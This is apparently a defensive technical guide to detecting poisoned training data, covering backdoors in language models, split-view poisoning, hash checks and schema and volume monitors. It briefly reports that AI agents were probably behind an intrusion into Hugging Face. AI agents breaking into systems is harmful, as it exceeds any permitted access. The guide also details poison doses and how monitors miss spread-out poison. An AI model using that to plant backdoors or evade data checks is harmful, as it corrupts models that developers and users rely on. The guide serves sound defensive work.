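# Monitoring training data pipelines for signs of poisoning

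## What data poisoning is and what a pipeline monitor can see

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change what a machine-learning model learns. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes it as an attack on the training stage, unlike attacks that feed misleading inputs to a finished model. The agency traces the first known case to 2006, an attack on the automatic generation of computer worm signatures. Teams are vulnerable because they train on web pages, purchased datasets, user logs and contractors' labels that they did not write and cannot fully check.

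*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts defences against poisoning into six families, most of which act on the training procedure or the finished model. Pipeline monitoring belongs to the family called training data sanitization, which removes harmful examples before a model learns from them. A monitor is software that compares each incoming batch of data with a baseline of earlier or trusted data. A batch is data that enters the pipeline together, such as one day of records or one dataset release. Suspicious material goes into quarantine, where it stays unaltered and out of training until somebody has investigated it. Engineers built most monitoring software to catch ordinary faults like a broken export or a renamed column, so its value against an attacker needs separate evidence.

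### From collection to training

A record usually begins outside the team's control, on a web page, on a user's device or in a supplier's database. An outsider may be able to poison the data at this first stage, collection, without breaking into anything. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M at about $60. LAION-400M is a public collection of 400 million captioned images, so 0.01% is about 40,000 images. The method relies on web links whose content changes after the collection's makers list them.

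Next, during ingestion, the pipeline fetches the record or receives it from a supplier and copies it into storage. In supply-chain injection, a supplier, or an intruder at the supplier or at a hosting service, alters a whole release at this stage. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US NSA and partner agencies, places both supply-chain risks and maliciously modified data at the collection and processing stage.

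Next, cleaning code deduplicates, filters and converts the data. The people with access at this stage are mostly insiders or intruders using an insider's credentials, and they can change the rows or the code that processes them. Cleaning can also accidentally change how much of the data is poisoned. A duplicate filter may discard some poisoned rows, and a filter that discards only clean rows raises the poisoned share of what remains.

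Labelling often involves outsiders again. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, point out that external contractors often gather the data for fine-tuning (the later training that adapts a model to a task) and that adversaries could infiltrate these contractors. They add that the feasibility of this route is less well studied than that of poisoning the web. Some teams outsource the last stage, training, entirely to another company. Cinà and colleagues note that a malicious trainer can then use data the customer never sees, and no monitor on the customer's pipeline would detect it.

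The monitor's position on this path therefore affects what it can detect. At ingestion, it cannot check labels that contractors will add later. Just before training, it can read everything, but it will miss any changes an insider makes after that last reading.

### Kinds of poison and their traces

Cinà and colleagues use the term "indiscriminate poisoning" for poisoning that degrades a model generally. The simplest version flips the labels of some examples and leaves the inputs alone. To do much harm, it has to disturb the relation between inputs and labels across a sizeable share of the data. Cinà and colleagues' survey counts anything up to 10% of the training set as a small amount of poison, which gives an idea of the sizes researchers have assumed. The damage also shows up afterwards as lower accuracy on clean test data. But the individual records can still look ordinary, because a flipped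 row has valid fields and plausible values. If flips run in both directions, the label totals barely change either.

Targeted poisoning makes a model misclassify particular inputs, say one account or one image, while everything else works as before. The data must contain examples that shift the model's decision for inputs near the target. Here "near" means close in the model's internal representation, the numbers into which a network converts each input, where two pictures that look unrelated to a person may be close together. The attack need not lower overall accuracy or repeat a marker across examples, and the defender generally does not know which input to protect. Cinà and colleagues also describe attacks on a whole subpopulation of inputs, which presumably leave more for a monitor to find.

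A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input. Poisoned data creates one by teaching the model to associate the trigger with the behaviour. *TraceGuard* (2026), a paper on filtering poisoned multimodal data, argues from this that at least one pattern must recur among the poisoned examples, and that the examples carrying it must jointly shift the model. The argument uses influence analysis, a family of methods for approximating how each training example changes the trained model. The estimated effects of the poisoned examples must add up to at least the minimum needed for the attack to succeed. A pattern's strength combines the number of poisoned examples that carry it with their average contribution, so the fewer examples carry it, the more each must contribute on average.

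The argument relies on an approximation and shows only that a trace exists. A monitor may still be measuring something other than that trace. Triggers can be a small fixed patch in an image, a faint change across the whole picture, a pair of sunglasses on a face, or, in text, a grammatical template or a writing style. A backdoor also need not noticeably reduce the model's performance. Souly and colleagues compared a backdoored language model of 6.9 billion parameters with its clean counterpart on eight standard benchmarks, and no score differed by more than one percentage point.

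Correct labels do not rule out poisoning. In clean-label poisoning, every example has the label a careful annotator would give it, but the attacker slightly changes some inputs to alter their internal representation in the model. Clean-label attacks exist for all three aims above. Checking labels cannot detect them, and *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), another survey, concludes that defences have to look for anomalies in the learned features or in the course of training. These attacks typically require more computation and better knowledge of the model or a substitute dataset. Cinà and colleagues report that clean-label attacks meant to degrade a deep network's general performance must also alter a high fraction of the training set, which they doubt many attackers could do.

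### Why the dose needs two numbers

Dose, the amount of poison present, can be measured as a count of examples or as a fraction of the data. A fixed count becomes a smaller fraction as the dataset grows. Earlier experiments on language models mostly fixed the fraction, for instance at 0.1%. At that fraction, an attacker would have to supply 260 million tokens (word fragments) to poison a training run of 260 billion, and the number would grow with each larger model.

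Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested whether attackers face that burden. They trained language models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using about 20 tokens per parameter, which is close to the most efficient amount. The largest models were therefore trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text at random positions. They repeated the two smallest sizes with half and with double the clean text, which made 24 configurations, and trained each configuration three times, for 72 models in all.

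The team tried to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. They measured the effect by comparing the perplexity of outputs, or how unpredictable the text is, with and without the trigger. A rise above 50 meant the text was noticeably broken. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

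Fine-tuning gave similar results. When the group taught GPT-3.5-turbo, a commercial OpenAI model, to switch to German after a trigger, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. But changing the learning rate, which sets how much the model changes at each training step, shifted the number required from 20 examples to 90. So a defender cannot treat 250, or any other number in the paper, as a safe limit.

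By its own account, the study tested only a narrow set of simple behaviours and did not show that such backdoors survive the realistic safety training that follows pretraining. In a small trial within the study, simulated safety training almost eliminated the German-switching backdoor in a pretrained model. Anthropic's summary adds that the pattern may not hold for larger models, and that earlier research found backdoors in code, or around safety guardrails, harder to plant than gibberish. An outside assessment, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), notes that the largest model in the study was far smaller than frontier models, and that the result does not prove that 250 documents could install a complex data-stealing behaviour in one of those. The study is still strong evidence that, for simple backdoors and within the sizes tested, success depends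 on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data.

*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* states the finding more broadly, as a fact about the efficacy of poisoning, and that goes too far. General loss of quality does depend on the fraction. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained poisoned and clean language models in matched pairs and compared their perplexity on clean text. If Δ is the relative increase in perplexity and ε the poisoned fraction, their measurements fit a power law,

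Δ ≈ C·εᵃ,

where C and a vary with model size and with the length of training. Dilution helps the defender under such a law. With a = 1, a tenfold cut in the fraction cuts the damage tenfold; with a = 2, a hundredfold. Halder and colleagues prove that a smooth training problem would generically give a = 2: at the clean optimum the loss surface is flat, so a shift in the parameters proportional to ε raises the loss only in proportion to ε². Their fitted exponents were not whole numbers, and they offer as a mechanism data in which rare examples carry much of the signal. They also used larger fractions than the backdoor studies do, so the fitted law gives no direct guide to a dose of 0.00016%.

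A monitor that tracks batch averages can miss a simple backdoor, because the averages shift with the fraction of poisoned examples while the backdoor's success depends on their number. As the amount of clean data grows, a fixed number of poisoned examples changes the averages less but may still have its full effect on the model.

### Four signals

A monitor can use four kinds of signal. The first is the schema, which specifies the fields a batch must have and their types, permitted values and rates of missing data. A date that arrives as free text violates the schema. A volume anomaly is an unexpected number of records, in total or from one source, label or group. Drift is a change in the distribution of the data between the baseline and a new batch, such as the average purchase doubling overnight. An outlier score is a detector's numerical rating of how unusual a single example is.

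All four also respond to innocent events, such as customers changing their habits in December or a supplier renaming a column without telling anyone. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), which published the same joint guidance as the NSA, lists data drift as a separate risk from maliciously modified data. A monitor therefore raises a flag to mark an example or a statistic as suspicious, but only some flags deserve an alert, which is a request for a person or a system to act.

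Volume and drift checks test a whole batch. They can detect a small distortion that recurs across many rows, even if no single row looks odd, but they show only that something changed, and someone still has to find the rows responsible. Outlier scores apply to individual examples, and a schema check can reject either one malformed row or a whole delivery. Checking rows individually avoids much of the dilution that occurs when a few bad rows are averaged into a large batch, but it requires many more decisions. A daily batch check that wrongly fires on 1% of clean days produces three or four false alarms a year, whereas a row check that wrongly fires on 1% of clean rows produces 10,000 a day on a daily batch of a million.

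### A running example and three measures

Suppose a team retrains a classifier every day on a batch of 1,000,000 rows from 200 sources. Each row has a source name, a timestamp, features and a label. One day's batch contains 250 poisoned rows.

The dose is thus 250 rows by count and 0.025% by fraction. An average source supplies 5,000 rows, so if all the poison came through one such source, it would make up 5% of that source's rows. If it were spread evenly over the 200 sources, each would contain one or two poisoned rows. Souly and colleagues also used 250 in their experiment, but they were counting documents, which averaged 1,680 tokens and were used to train language models. Their results don't show that 250 rows of a table would plant a backdoor in a classifier.

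Three measures describe how well a detector does on such a batch. The detection rate, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of poisoned rows that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of clean rows that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged rows that are poisoned or faulty. The counts below are invented and, for simplicity, describe a day without ordinary faults.

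| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Poisoned rows | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| Clean rows | 9,800 | 989,950 | 999,750 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

The detection rate is 200 out of 250, or 80%, and the false-positive rate is 9,800 out of 999,750, or just under 1%. Despite these rates, precision is only 200 out of 10,000, or 2%, because poisoned rows are so rare in the batch. An analyst reviewing the flagged rows would read 49 clean ones for every poisoned one. The same three measures apply to checks on whole batches, with days or deliveries in place of rows.

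## Verifying data that comes from outside suppliers

Before a team measures how unusual an outside batch looks, it can check where the batch came from and whether its files are identical to the ones the supplier published. Because these checks work file by file, they can detect one altered file in a million about as easily as half a million. They cannot show that the supplier's own copy was free of poisoned data.

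### The intake procedure

The first step is to record the supplier's exact account name, the address, the release version, the download time and the person or job that fetched the data. The NSA and its partner agencies recommend a signed ledger that only allows additions, so that nobody can quietly rewrite the history. If a supplier later turns out to be compromised, the team can use these records to find which models were trained on its data.

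Next, the team pins the version, meaning that the training job is set to use one exact release until somebody approves another. A job that always fetches the latest release will pick up changes nobody has reviewed. Version labels such as "v2" are weak pins, because the owner can usually attach the same label to different files. An identifier computed from the files is safer, and a stored copy of the files is safer still.

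A cryptographic hash function converts a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The usual choice, SHA-256, produces 64 characters. Identical files always produce the same hash, and changing a single byte produces an entirely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so matching hashes are very strong evidence that two files are identical.

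In the third step, the team checks the files it received against a signed manifest, which lists every file in the release with its hash. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature belongs to exactly that list. The team computes hashes from its files and compares them with those in the manifest. It should get the public key through a different channel from the data, since an intruder who controls the download page could replace both.

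The comparison has to cover missing files too. *LoCaR* (2026), a computer-vision paper, describes a public copy of the image dataset RefCOCOg that lacked its training files. When the researchers requested them, the loading software returned the validation and test files instead. The split name, number of examples and feature statistics all looked plausible. This was an ordinary fault rather than poisoning, and checking the file list against a manifest would have exposed it.

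The fourth step is to list what the supplier has added, removed or changed since the last release, and the fifth is to inspect any code that comes with the data.

### Comparing a release with the previous one

Suppose a supplier's March release has 100,000 files, each containing one labelled image, and the April release has 100,000 files with the same names. Matching the two manifests by file name gives this result:

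| Result of the comparison | Files |
|---|---:|
| Same name, same hash | 99,960 |
| Same name, different hash | 40 |
| Only in the April release | 0 |
| Only in the March release | 0 |

A single hash of the whole release would have shown only that something changed. The 40 files are 0.04% of the data, too few to change most batch averages, but one person can look at all of them in a few minutes. This check is worth doing because a few dozen poisoned examples were sometimes enough for an attack to succeed in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments.

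All 40 files will match the April manifest, because the supplier computed that manifest after changing them. The reviewer therefore has to check whether the release notes explain the changes and whether the changes cluster. If 200 contributors supplied the images in equal numbers, 40 random corrections would involve about 36 contributors. Forty changes to one contributor's images would need an explanation, though it may be a harmless one, such as a faulty camera. A source that had suddenly grown would also need an explanation.

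This comparison can't show which rows changed within a file. If each file held 10,000 rows, up to 400,000 rows could have changed, and the team would have to hash or compare individual rows to find the ones that did.

A file's hash depends on its bytes, which can differ even when the content is the same. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) gives an example from MalNet-Image, a dataset of Android apps converted into pictures. No file hash occurred twice, yet 16.6% of the images were exact duplicates, because repackaged apps can contain identical code. This can also be a problem when comparing two releases of a dataset. If a supplier edits 40 of 100,000 images but re-saves all of them, every hash changes, and the hashes no longer show which images were edited. Also hashing the decoded pixels avoids this problem, as long as re-saving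 leaves the pixels unchanged.

### Inspecting the loading code

Datasets often come with programs that download, unpack or convert them. A malicious program in a signed release passes the hash check like any other file. Somebody should therefore read the code separately and run it first on a machine that holds no passwords and cannot reach other systems. Accepting only plain formats such as CSV or Parquet is simpler, because they need no code from the supplier.

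Hugging Face, a company that hosts public models and datasets, said in a forum reply, *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*, that it had switched off previews for datasets with scripts because people were abusing them. Version 4.0.0 of its datasets library then removed support for loading scripts. Users can easily undo this protection. In another forum thread, *Cannot load Conll2003*, someone whose dataset no longer loaded was advised to use a copy under a different account or return to version 3.6.0 of the library. The copy comes from a new supplier, so it needs its own intake check, and the older library can still run scripts.

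Some files that look like data can run code. Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026) describes a flaw, since fixed, that let a malicious checkpoint (a file of saved model weights) run code when a user opened it.

### Data altered after the publisher recorded it

Hashes work best against changes made after the publisher records them and before the customer downloads the data. Many large image datasets are open to such changes because they are only lists of links and captions, and each customer fetches the images from the web. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that anyone who buys an expired domain can serve new content at the old addresses. They call this split-view poisoning because the publisher and the customer see different things at the same link.

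The researchers examined ten datasets. Expired domains had hosted 0.29% of the images in LAION-2B-en, released in 2022, and 6.48% of those in PubFig, a collection of celebrity faces from 2010. The other eight fell in between, and older datasets generally had more expired links. The $60 estimate for poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M also comes from this study. It is based on domain prices from July 2023 and covers control of the domains for one year.

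Carlini and colleagues tested whether anyone still downloaded these datasets by buying six expired domains for each and logging the requests, all of which they answered with "not found". Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy of LAION-400M without changing the captions. Models trained on that copy misclassified a chosen image in 60% of trials.

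The researchers found no sign that anyone had carried out such an attack. They searched for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. For CC3M, a dataset of 3.3 million images, they had the original files and could check how similar the current images were. Among domains hosting more than ten images, they found one where both had changed, and it belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, but they inspected only a few thousand of the more than 4 million domains there that hosted at least one modified image.

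*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* proposes that the publisher add a SHA-256 hash of each image to the dataset's list of URLs, and that the download program discard any image that does not match its hash. This would stop split-view poisoning, but it would also discard images that websites have resized, cropped or re-encoded for ordinary reasons. Of CC3M's 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. A strict check would therefore discard 62% of the surviving images, nearly all of them presumably harmless.

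A perceptual hash, which tolerates small visual changes, would keep many of these images. But an attacker can craft a poisoned image with the same perceptual hash as the original, so the researchers do not consider perceptual hashing a meaningful defence.

A team that needs to keep more of its data could quarantine the mismatches and first check domains with a new registration date. In CC3M, only three domains with more than ten images had both exact-hash mismatches and a new registration date, and none of them was serving poison. This shortcut would miss a hacked site whose owner had not changed, and checking only larger domains would miss poison on small ones.

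Publishers have partly adopted hashes as a defence. According to Carlini and colleagues, six of the datasets, including CC3M and LAION-400M, now come with hashes of the image contents. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they logged. But three large datasets released in 2023, after the first version of the paper, had no such hashes. The face datasets PubFig (since version 1.2) and FaceScrub already came with hashes, yet only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them.

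Some datasets are still distributed as lists of links. *Theia* (2026) describes rebuilding part of Incidents1M, a collection of disaster photographs that its publisher distributes as labels and web addresses. The researchers' program kept each file under a temporary name until it had fully downloaded and passed a check, to guard against partial downloads and error pages saved as images. These precautions would not detect a valid image that had replaced the one the publisher labelled; only a hash from the publisher would reveal the substitution.

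### Data that was bad when recorded

If the data is already poisoned when the publisher computes the hashes, the poisoned data will pass verification. This can happen even with an honest publisher. Collecting the COYO-700M image dataset took nearly a year, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that anyone could have bought for less than $1,000. Hashes computed at the time of collection would have let customers detect any images replaced later, but hashes computed on release day could have been made from the replacements. Customers should therefore ask publishers whether they computed hashes and when.

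Carlini and colleagues studied a purer case of this failure in Wikipedia, which publishes a full copy of itself twice a month. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but a malicious edit that is live at the moment of copying stays in that copy permanently. The researchers call deliberately timing an edit this way "frontrunning". Without editing anything, they found that they could predict most copying times to within about 30 minutes and that roughly 32% of reversions took more than an hour.

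From these measurements, the researchers estimated that well-timed edits could have reached 6.5% of the articles in an English snapshot and between 0.95% and 25.3% in other languages. They acknowledge that limits on editing rates and bans on abusive addresses would probably keep an attacker well below these figures. Even so, the hash of a snapshot containing such edits would match for every customer who downloaded it.

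"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" proposes two changes to Wikipedia's snapshots. Copying articles in random order over 24 hours would protect 89.5% of them, if vandalism takes an average of 2.5 hours to detect and the attacker does not keep restoring the edits. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot back and apply corrections from trusted moderators before releasing it. Lengthening the window for corrections from five minutes to a day would raise the share of reversions that arrive in time from 50% to 90%. The second method delays publication, and neither method removes an edit that human reviewers accept. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness, but the paper does not report any change to the procedure. A customer can get some of the same benefit by using an older snapshot and checking the public edit history for later reversions.

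A general web crawl has no trusted original to compare with and no moderators. Carlini and colleagues suggest accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, which forces an attacker to control more sites. The rule would also discard most material that appears only once. Developers of language models typically filter web text for quality, but these filters assess the content and cannot establish where it came from.

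### A stolen account or signing key

The hash defence works only if the publisher is honest and nobody has broken into its systems. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) notes that standard procedures do not cover insiders, or outsiders who use false credentials to modify an existing dataset. Anyone with the publisher's signing key can change files, compute a new manifest and sign it, and the altered files will pass every check against that manifest.

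The team then needs a record that the intruder could not alter. Its stored copy of the previous manifest will still reveal the 40 changes, but a new customer has no such copy. Carlini and colleagues recommend public logs of what each publisher distributes, modelled on the logs of website security certificates. With such a log, an intruder could not secretly give one customer a different release from everyone else. Somebody would still have to notice that a logged release was fraudulent. Waiting a few days before adopting a new release gives the publisher time to discover a break-in. If a change looks suspicious, the team can telephone a person it already knows at the supplier.

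### Malicious code and poisoned examples on public hubs

Several attacks on public hubs in 2026 involved malicious code, which harms the computer that runs it. Poisoned examples instead damage a model trained on them, and they can be stored as plain text that a malware scanner would not flag. News reports about "malicious datasets" do not always distinguish between the two.

In July 2026, an attacker used a malicious dataset to break into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the dataset exploited weaknesses in a loader and in the handling of a configuration file to run code on a machine that processed datasets. The attacker then reached internal datasets and credentials. OpenAI later concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that a swarm of its own AI agents had probably carried out the attack. Hugging Face found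 no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, so the incident is not a known case of data poisoning, but it shows that an intake inspection of code should include configuration files.

Somebody copied the description of an OpenAI model called Privacy Filter into a Hugging Face repository with a similar name. The repository's loading script installed software that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, and investigators found six more repositories with a similar script, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026). The fake had about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, but HiddenLayer, the security company that identified it, believed the numbers were "almost certainly artificially inflated" (Infosecurity Magazine, *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*). Download counts are therefore poor evidence that a source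 is safe, and the intake record should include the exact account name. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*, describes a larger campaign that also led users to malware. Neither attack depended on training data.

Evidence of poisoned examples on a public hub is much weaker. Vechron's *I poisoned a Hugging Face dataset* describes, in the first person, a programming dataset in which 50 of 1,050 rows carried a backdoor. The writer claims that the dataset was online from October 2025 to April 2026 and was downloaded 2,400 times. The account survives as a repost and includes no independent confirmation or evidence that any model learned the backdoor. The writer also claims that loading a dataset runs code by default, which conflicts with the removal of loading scripts in version 4.0.0 of Hugging Face's `datasets` library. If the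 story is true, checking hashes would not have revealed the poisoned rows, because they were there from the first upload.

### Official guidance and law

In May 2025, the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published a data security sheet that gives the fullest official advice on these checks. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends this voluntary advice to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, among others.

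The agencies want publishers to attach a hash to every raw item and to periodically download the data at their own links again to check for changes. Customers should check the hashes at download, discard whatever fails, and sign the dataset when they ingest it. Anyone who later revises the data should sign the revision, and a permanent change, such as a resized image, should go into the database as a new entry. If the database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, the team should stop the run and audit the data.

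The NSA and its partners encourage customers to demand a formal certificate that a supplier's data is free of known compromised material. The certificate covers only compromised material the supplier knows about. To catch unknown poison, the agencies recommend anomaly detection before training, but they concede that it is currently impractical to prescribe precise methods for filtering web-scale data. They advise organisations without the resources for proper checks to avoid web-crawled datasets for now.

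The sheet advises against storing suspicious data, but a team that took this literally would delete the evidence it needed for an investigation. Keeping the data in quarantine, separate from the training store, preserves the evidence and still protects the model.

The EU's AI Act creates a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk. Under the fifth paragraph on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, protection against AI-specific weaknesses must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that manipulate training data or pre-trained components. The article does not mention hashes, manifests or any other technique, and it sets no detection rate. EU amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for the others, as The National Law Review reported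 that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

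## Checking the schema and volume of each batch

Hashes cannot reveal faults or poison that were already in the data when the supplier published it, so the next checks examine the contents. Schema and volume checks need little enough compute to run on every batch.

### Drafting and reviewing a schema

A training job usually runs to the end even when its input is bad, and the model learns from that input. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that Google built to find such problems early. Hundreds of product teams used it to check several petabytes of data a day. Google has released it publicly as TensorFlow Data Validation.

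A schema starts from a batch the team trusts, such as a month of records that people have already investigated. The software computes statistics for every field, including its type, the values it takes and how often it is missing, and uses these statistics to draft rules. According to TensorFlow's guide to the library, this draft is "best-effort" and users are expected to review and modify it. They then put it under version control, which records who changed what and when. The pipeline compares each later batch with the approved version. Once a schema exists, the drafting function keeps using it, so a bad batch does not automatically change the rules.

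For the running example of 1,000,000 rows a day from 200 sources, part of a reviewed schema might look like this. The fields and limits are invented.

| Field | Type | Permitted values | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Text | One of 200 approved names | Never |
| Timestamp | Date and time | Within the day of the batch | Never |
| Country | Text | One of 40 codes | At most 2% |
| Amount | Number | 0 to 10,000 | Never |
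| Refund | Number | 0 to 10,000 | At most 95% |
| Label | Whole number | 0 or 1 | Never |

Some rules involve more than one field. For example, a refund should not exceed the purchase amount. This rule depends on the business, so someone who knows the data has to write it. TensorFlow's library has a built-in rule for one common case, in which one field lists categories and another lists their weights. The rule checks that the two lists are the same length. The schema can also vary with how the data is used. Training rows need a label, but the rows that a finished model receives have none, so TensorFlow lets one schema cover several "environments".

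Ranges need the most careful review. Suppose the trusted data covers 30 ordinary days and the draft schema sets the upper limit at the largest amount in that data. If the next day is just like the others, the largest amount of all 31 days is equally likely to fall on any of them, so the new day has a 1 in 31 chance of exceeding the limit. Setting limits this way for 50 numeric fields would produce about 1.6 false alarms a day. A reviewer can avoid most of these by basing each limit on a known constraint, such as the largest payment the system accepts.

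The Google system also looks for gaps in the schema. According to Colyer's *Data validation for machine learning*, a summary of the paper, the system generates artificial rows that satisfy the schema and runs the training code on them. For example, code that takes the logarithm of a field will fail if the schema describes the field only as a whole number, because that permits zero and negative values. About 6% of these test runs found an error, caused by either a wrong assumption in the code or a schema that was too loose.

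Amazon's deequ library drafts rules in a similar way. The paper *deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines* describes tools that suggest rules from a profile of the data and derive thresholds from past quality measurements. Any such tool reproduces faults in the data it starts from. If the trusted month already contains poisoned rows with an odd country code, the draft will list that code as permitted, and a reviewer who doesn't recognise it has to ask where it came from.

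TensorFlow's pipeline validates data both before and after the code that transforms it. A team that validates only afterwards can miss faults that the transformation has hidden. For example, if a cleaning step replaces every unknown country code with "other", no later rule can detect the unknown codes.

### New values and valid-looking poison

A new category is the easiest problem for a schema check to catch. The check compares each distinct value in the batch with the list of allowed values. If just one row in the day's million has a country code that is not on the list of 40, the check flags it, no matter how many clean rows surround it.

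This works only if the rule allows no exceptions. Teams often tolerate a few violations to avoid alerts about typing errors. If the limit for unknown codes is 0.1%, up to 1,000 rows a day can contain them without an alert. Limits on missing values have the same weakness. If 1.5% of rows normally lack a country, another 250 such rows raise the figure to 1.525%, still well under the 2% limit in the table. The team can keep the tolerance for alerts and still flag every violating row, so that it can check those rows when something else looks wrong.

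The schema check would miss all 250 poisoned rows in the running example if each had an approved source, a timestamp from the right day, an ordinary amount and a label of 0 or 1. Rules that compare fields narrow the attacker's choices a little, because the values in a row must also be consistent with each other. But these rules can catch a wrong label only when the other fields determine the right one, and such rows don't need a trained classifier to label them.

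Colyer describes an outage at Google in which even an accidental fault looked valid. A request for data began to fail for some records and returned the error code −1. The field was supposed to hold integers, so −1 was a permitted value. The records became training data for a model that Google retrained every day, and the model learned to predict −1 for the affected part of the data. A rule that required positive numbers would have flagged the fault on the first day, but somebody would have had to think of the rule beforehand. Counting how often each value occurred could also have revealed the fault, because −1 had become much more common.

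A schema can check even less in free text. The poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor would presumably satisfy any rule that required non-empty text below a certain length.

Google's experience is good evidence that schema checks are useful for catching ordinary faults. Colyer reports that product teams fixed most of the anomalies the system detected in a 30-day period, so most alerts were apparently worth reading. Zinkevich and colleagues list the benefits as earlier detection of errors, better models, fewer hours of debugging and more attention to data when developing models. None of this measures how often the checks catch deliberate poisoning, and an attacker who has seen a sample of the data can make rows that fit the schema.

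### Changing the schema without losing the alarm

Schemas have to change because suppliers add products, countries and devices. When Google's system finds a value that is not on the list, it prompts the user to consider adding it. This is convenient for legitimate changes, but one click can also turn a violation into a permitted value. A script that accepts every suggestion is worse, because it adds the new value on the first day and the value then passes without an alert.

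A team should therefore never widen the schema automatically to silence an alert. Colyer says Google expects the owners of a pipeline to review and maintain the schema as carefully as they do source code. For example, the pipeline could quarantine the rows with the unknown value and let the rest of the batch through. Somebody would then look at the rows and ask the supplier what the value means, using a contact the team already had. If the explanation is convincing, that person would propose the change, a colleague would approve it, and the version history would record the reason. The team could then release the quarantined rows.

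Small changes also add up. If ten reviewers each raise a limit by 5% for a plausible reason, the final limit will be 63% higher than the first. Comparing the current schema with the original every few months would reveal this increase, which a reviewer who sees only the latest change would miss. It also helps to run a proposed schema on material the team has previously quarantined as bad, to see whether the new rules would let any of it through.

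### Counting rows by group

Volume checks can detect poisoned data that satisfies the schema if the attacker adds rows. TensorFlow's guide covers the contents of fields but describes no check on the number of records, so a team may have to set up its own counts. The simplest count is the daily total, but it is poor at detecting small numbers of poisoned rows.

Suppose the total in the running example has a standard deviation of 20,000 rows, meaning that it typically differs from its average by about that much. The 250 extra rows are then only 0.0125 standard deviations, far too few to notice. But suppose they all come from one small source that normally sends 100 rows, with a standard deviation of 10. The 250 extra rows put that source 25 standard deviations above normal.

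| Where the 250 extra rows appear | Normal count | Standard deviation | Excess in standard deviations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Whole batch | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 0.0125 |
| One small source with steady counts | 100 | 10 | 25 |
| One small source with irregular counts | 100 | 30 | 8.3 |
| Spread over 200 sources, as seen in one small source | 100 | 10 | 0.125 |

If the attacker spreads the rows over all 200 sources, the counts no longer reveal them. Even a source that normally sends only 100 rows would have 1.25 extra on average, or 0.125 standard deviations. Counting by source forces an attacker to control many sources or add rows slowly, but it doesn't help against one who can already write to all of them.

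With irregular counts, the one-source case still stands out at 8.3 standard deviations, but smaller additions are much harder to detect. Suppose the attacker sends the 250 rows over five days, 50 a day, and the team flags any day more than three standard deviations above the average. If the standard deviation is 10, each day is 5 standard deviations above average, and the team has a 98% chance of flagging the first day. If it is 30, each day is only 1.7 standard deviations above average, and the chance of flagging at least one of the five days is about 38%, assuming counts are normally distributed and independent from day to day.

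A source that suddenly becomes more irregular should get its own flag, because the extra variation can hide later additions. Quality engineers use charts to detect this kind of change in factory measurements. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares how quickly such charts detect a 50% rise in standard deviation. When both charts give a false alarm about every 251 measurements, one that accumulates evidence over time takes about 19 measurements on average to detect the rise, while one that judges each measurement separately takes 103.

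Other groupings can expose poison that counting by source would miss:

- By label. Poison that always has the same label raises that label's count. The rise is easiest to see within one source, where the normal count is small.
- By contributor. If 250 new accounts each submit one row, no account looks busy. The number of accounts submitting for the first time would still jump.
- By time of arrival. A million rows a day is an average of 694 a minute, so 250 rows arriving in the same minute would raise that minute's count by 36%. The team should use the time its own system recorded, because the supplier can write anything in the timestamp field.
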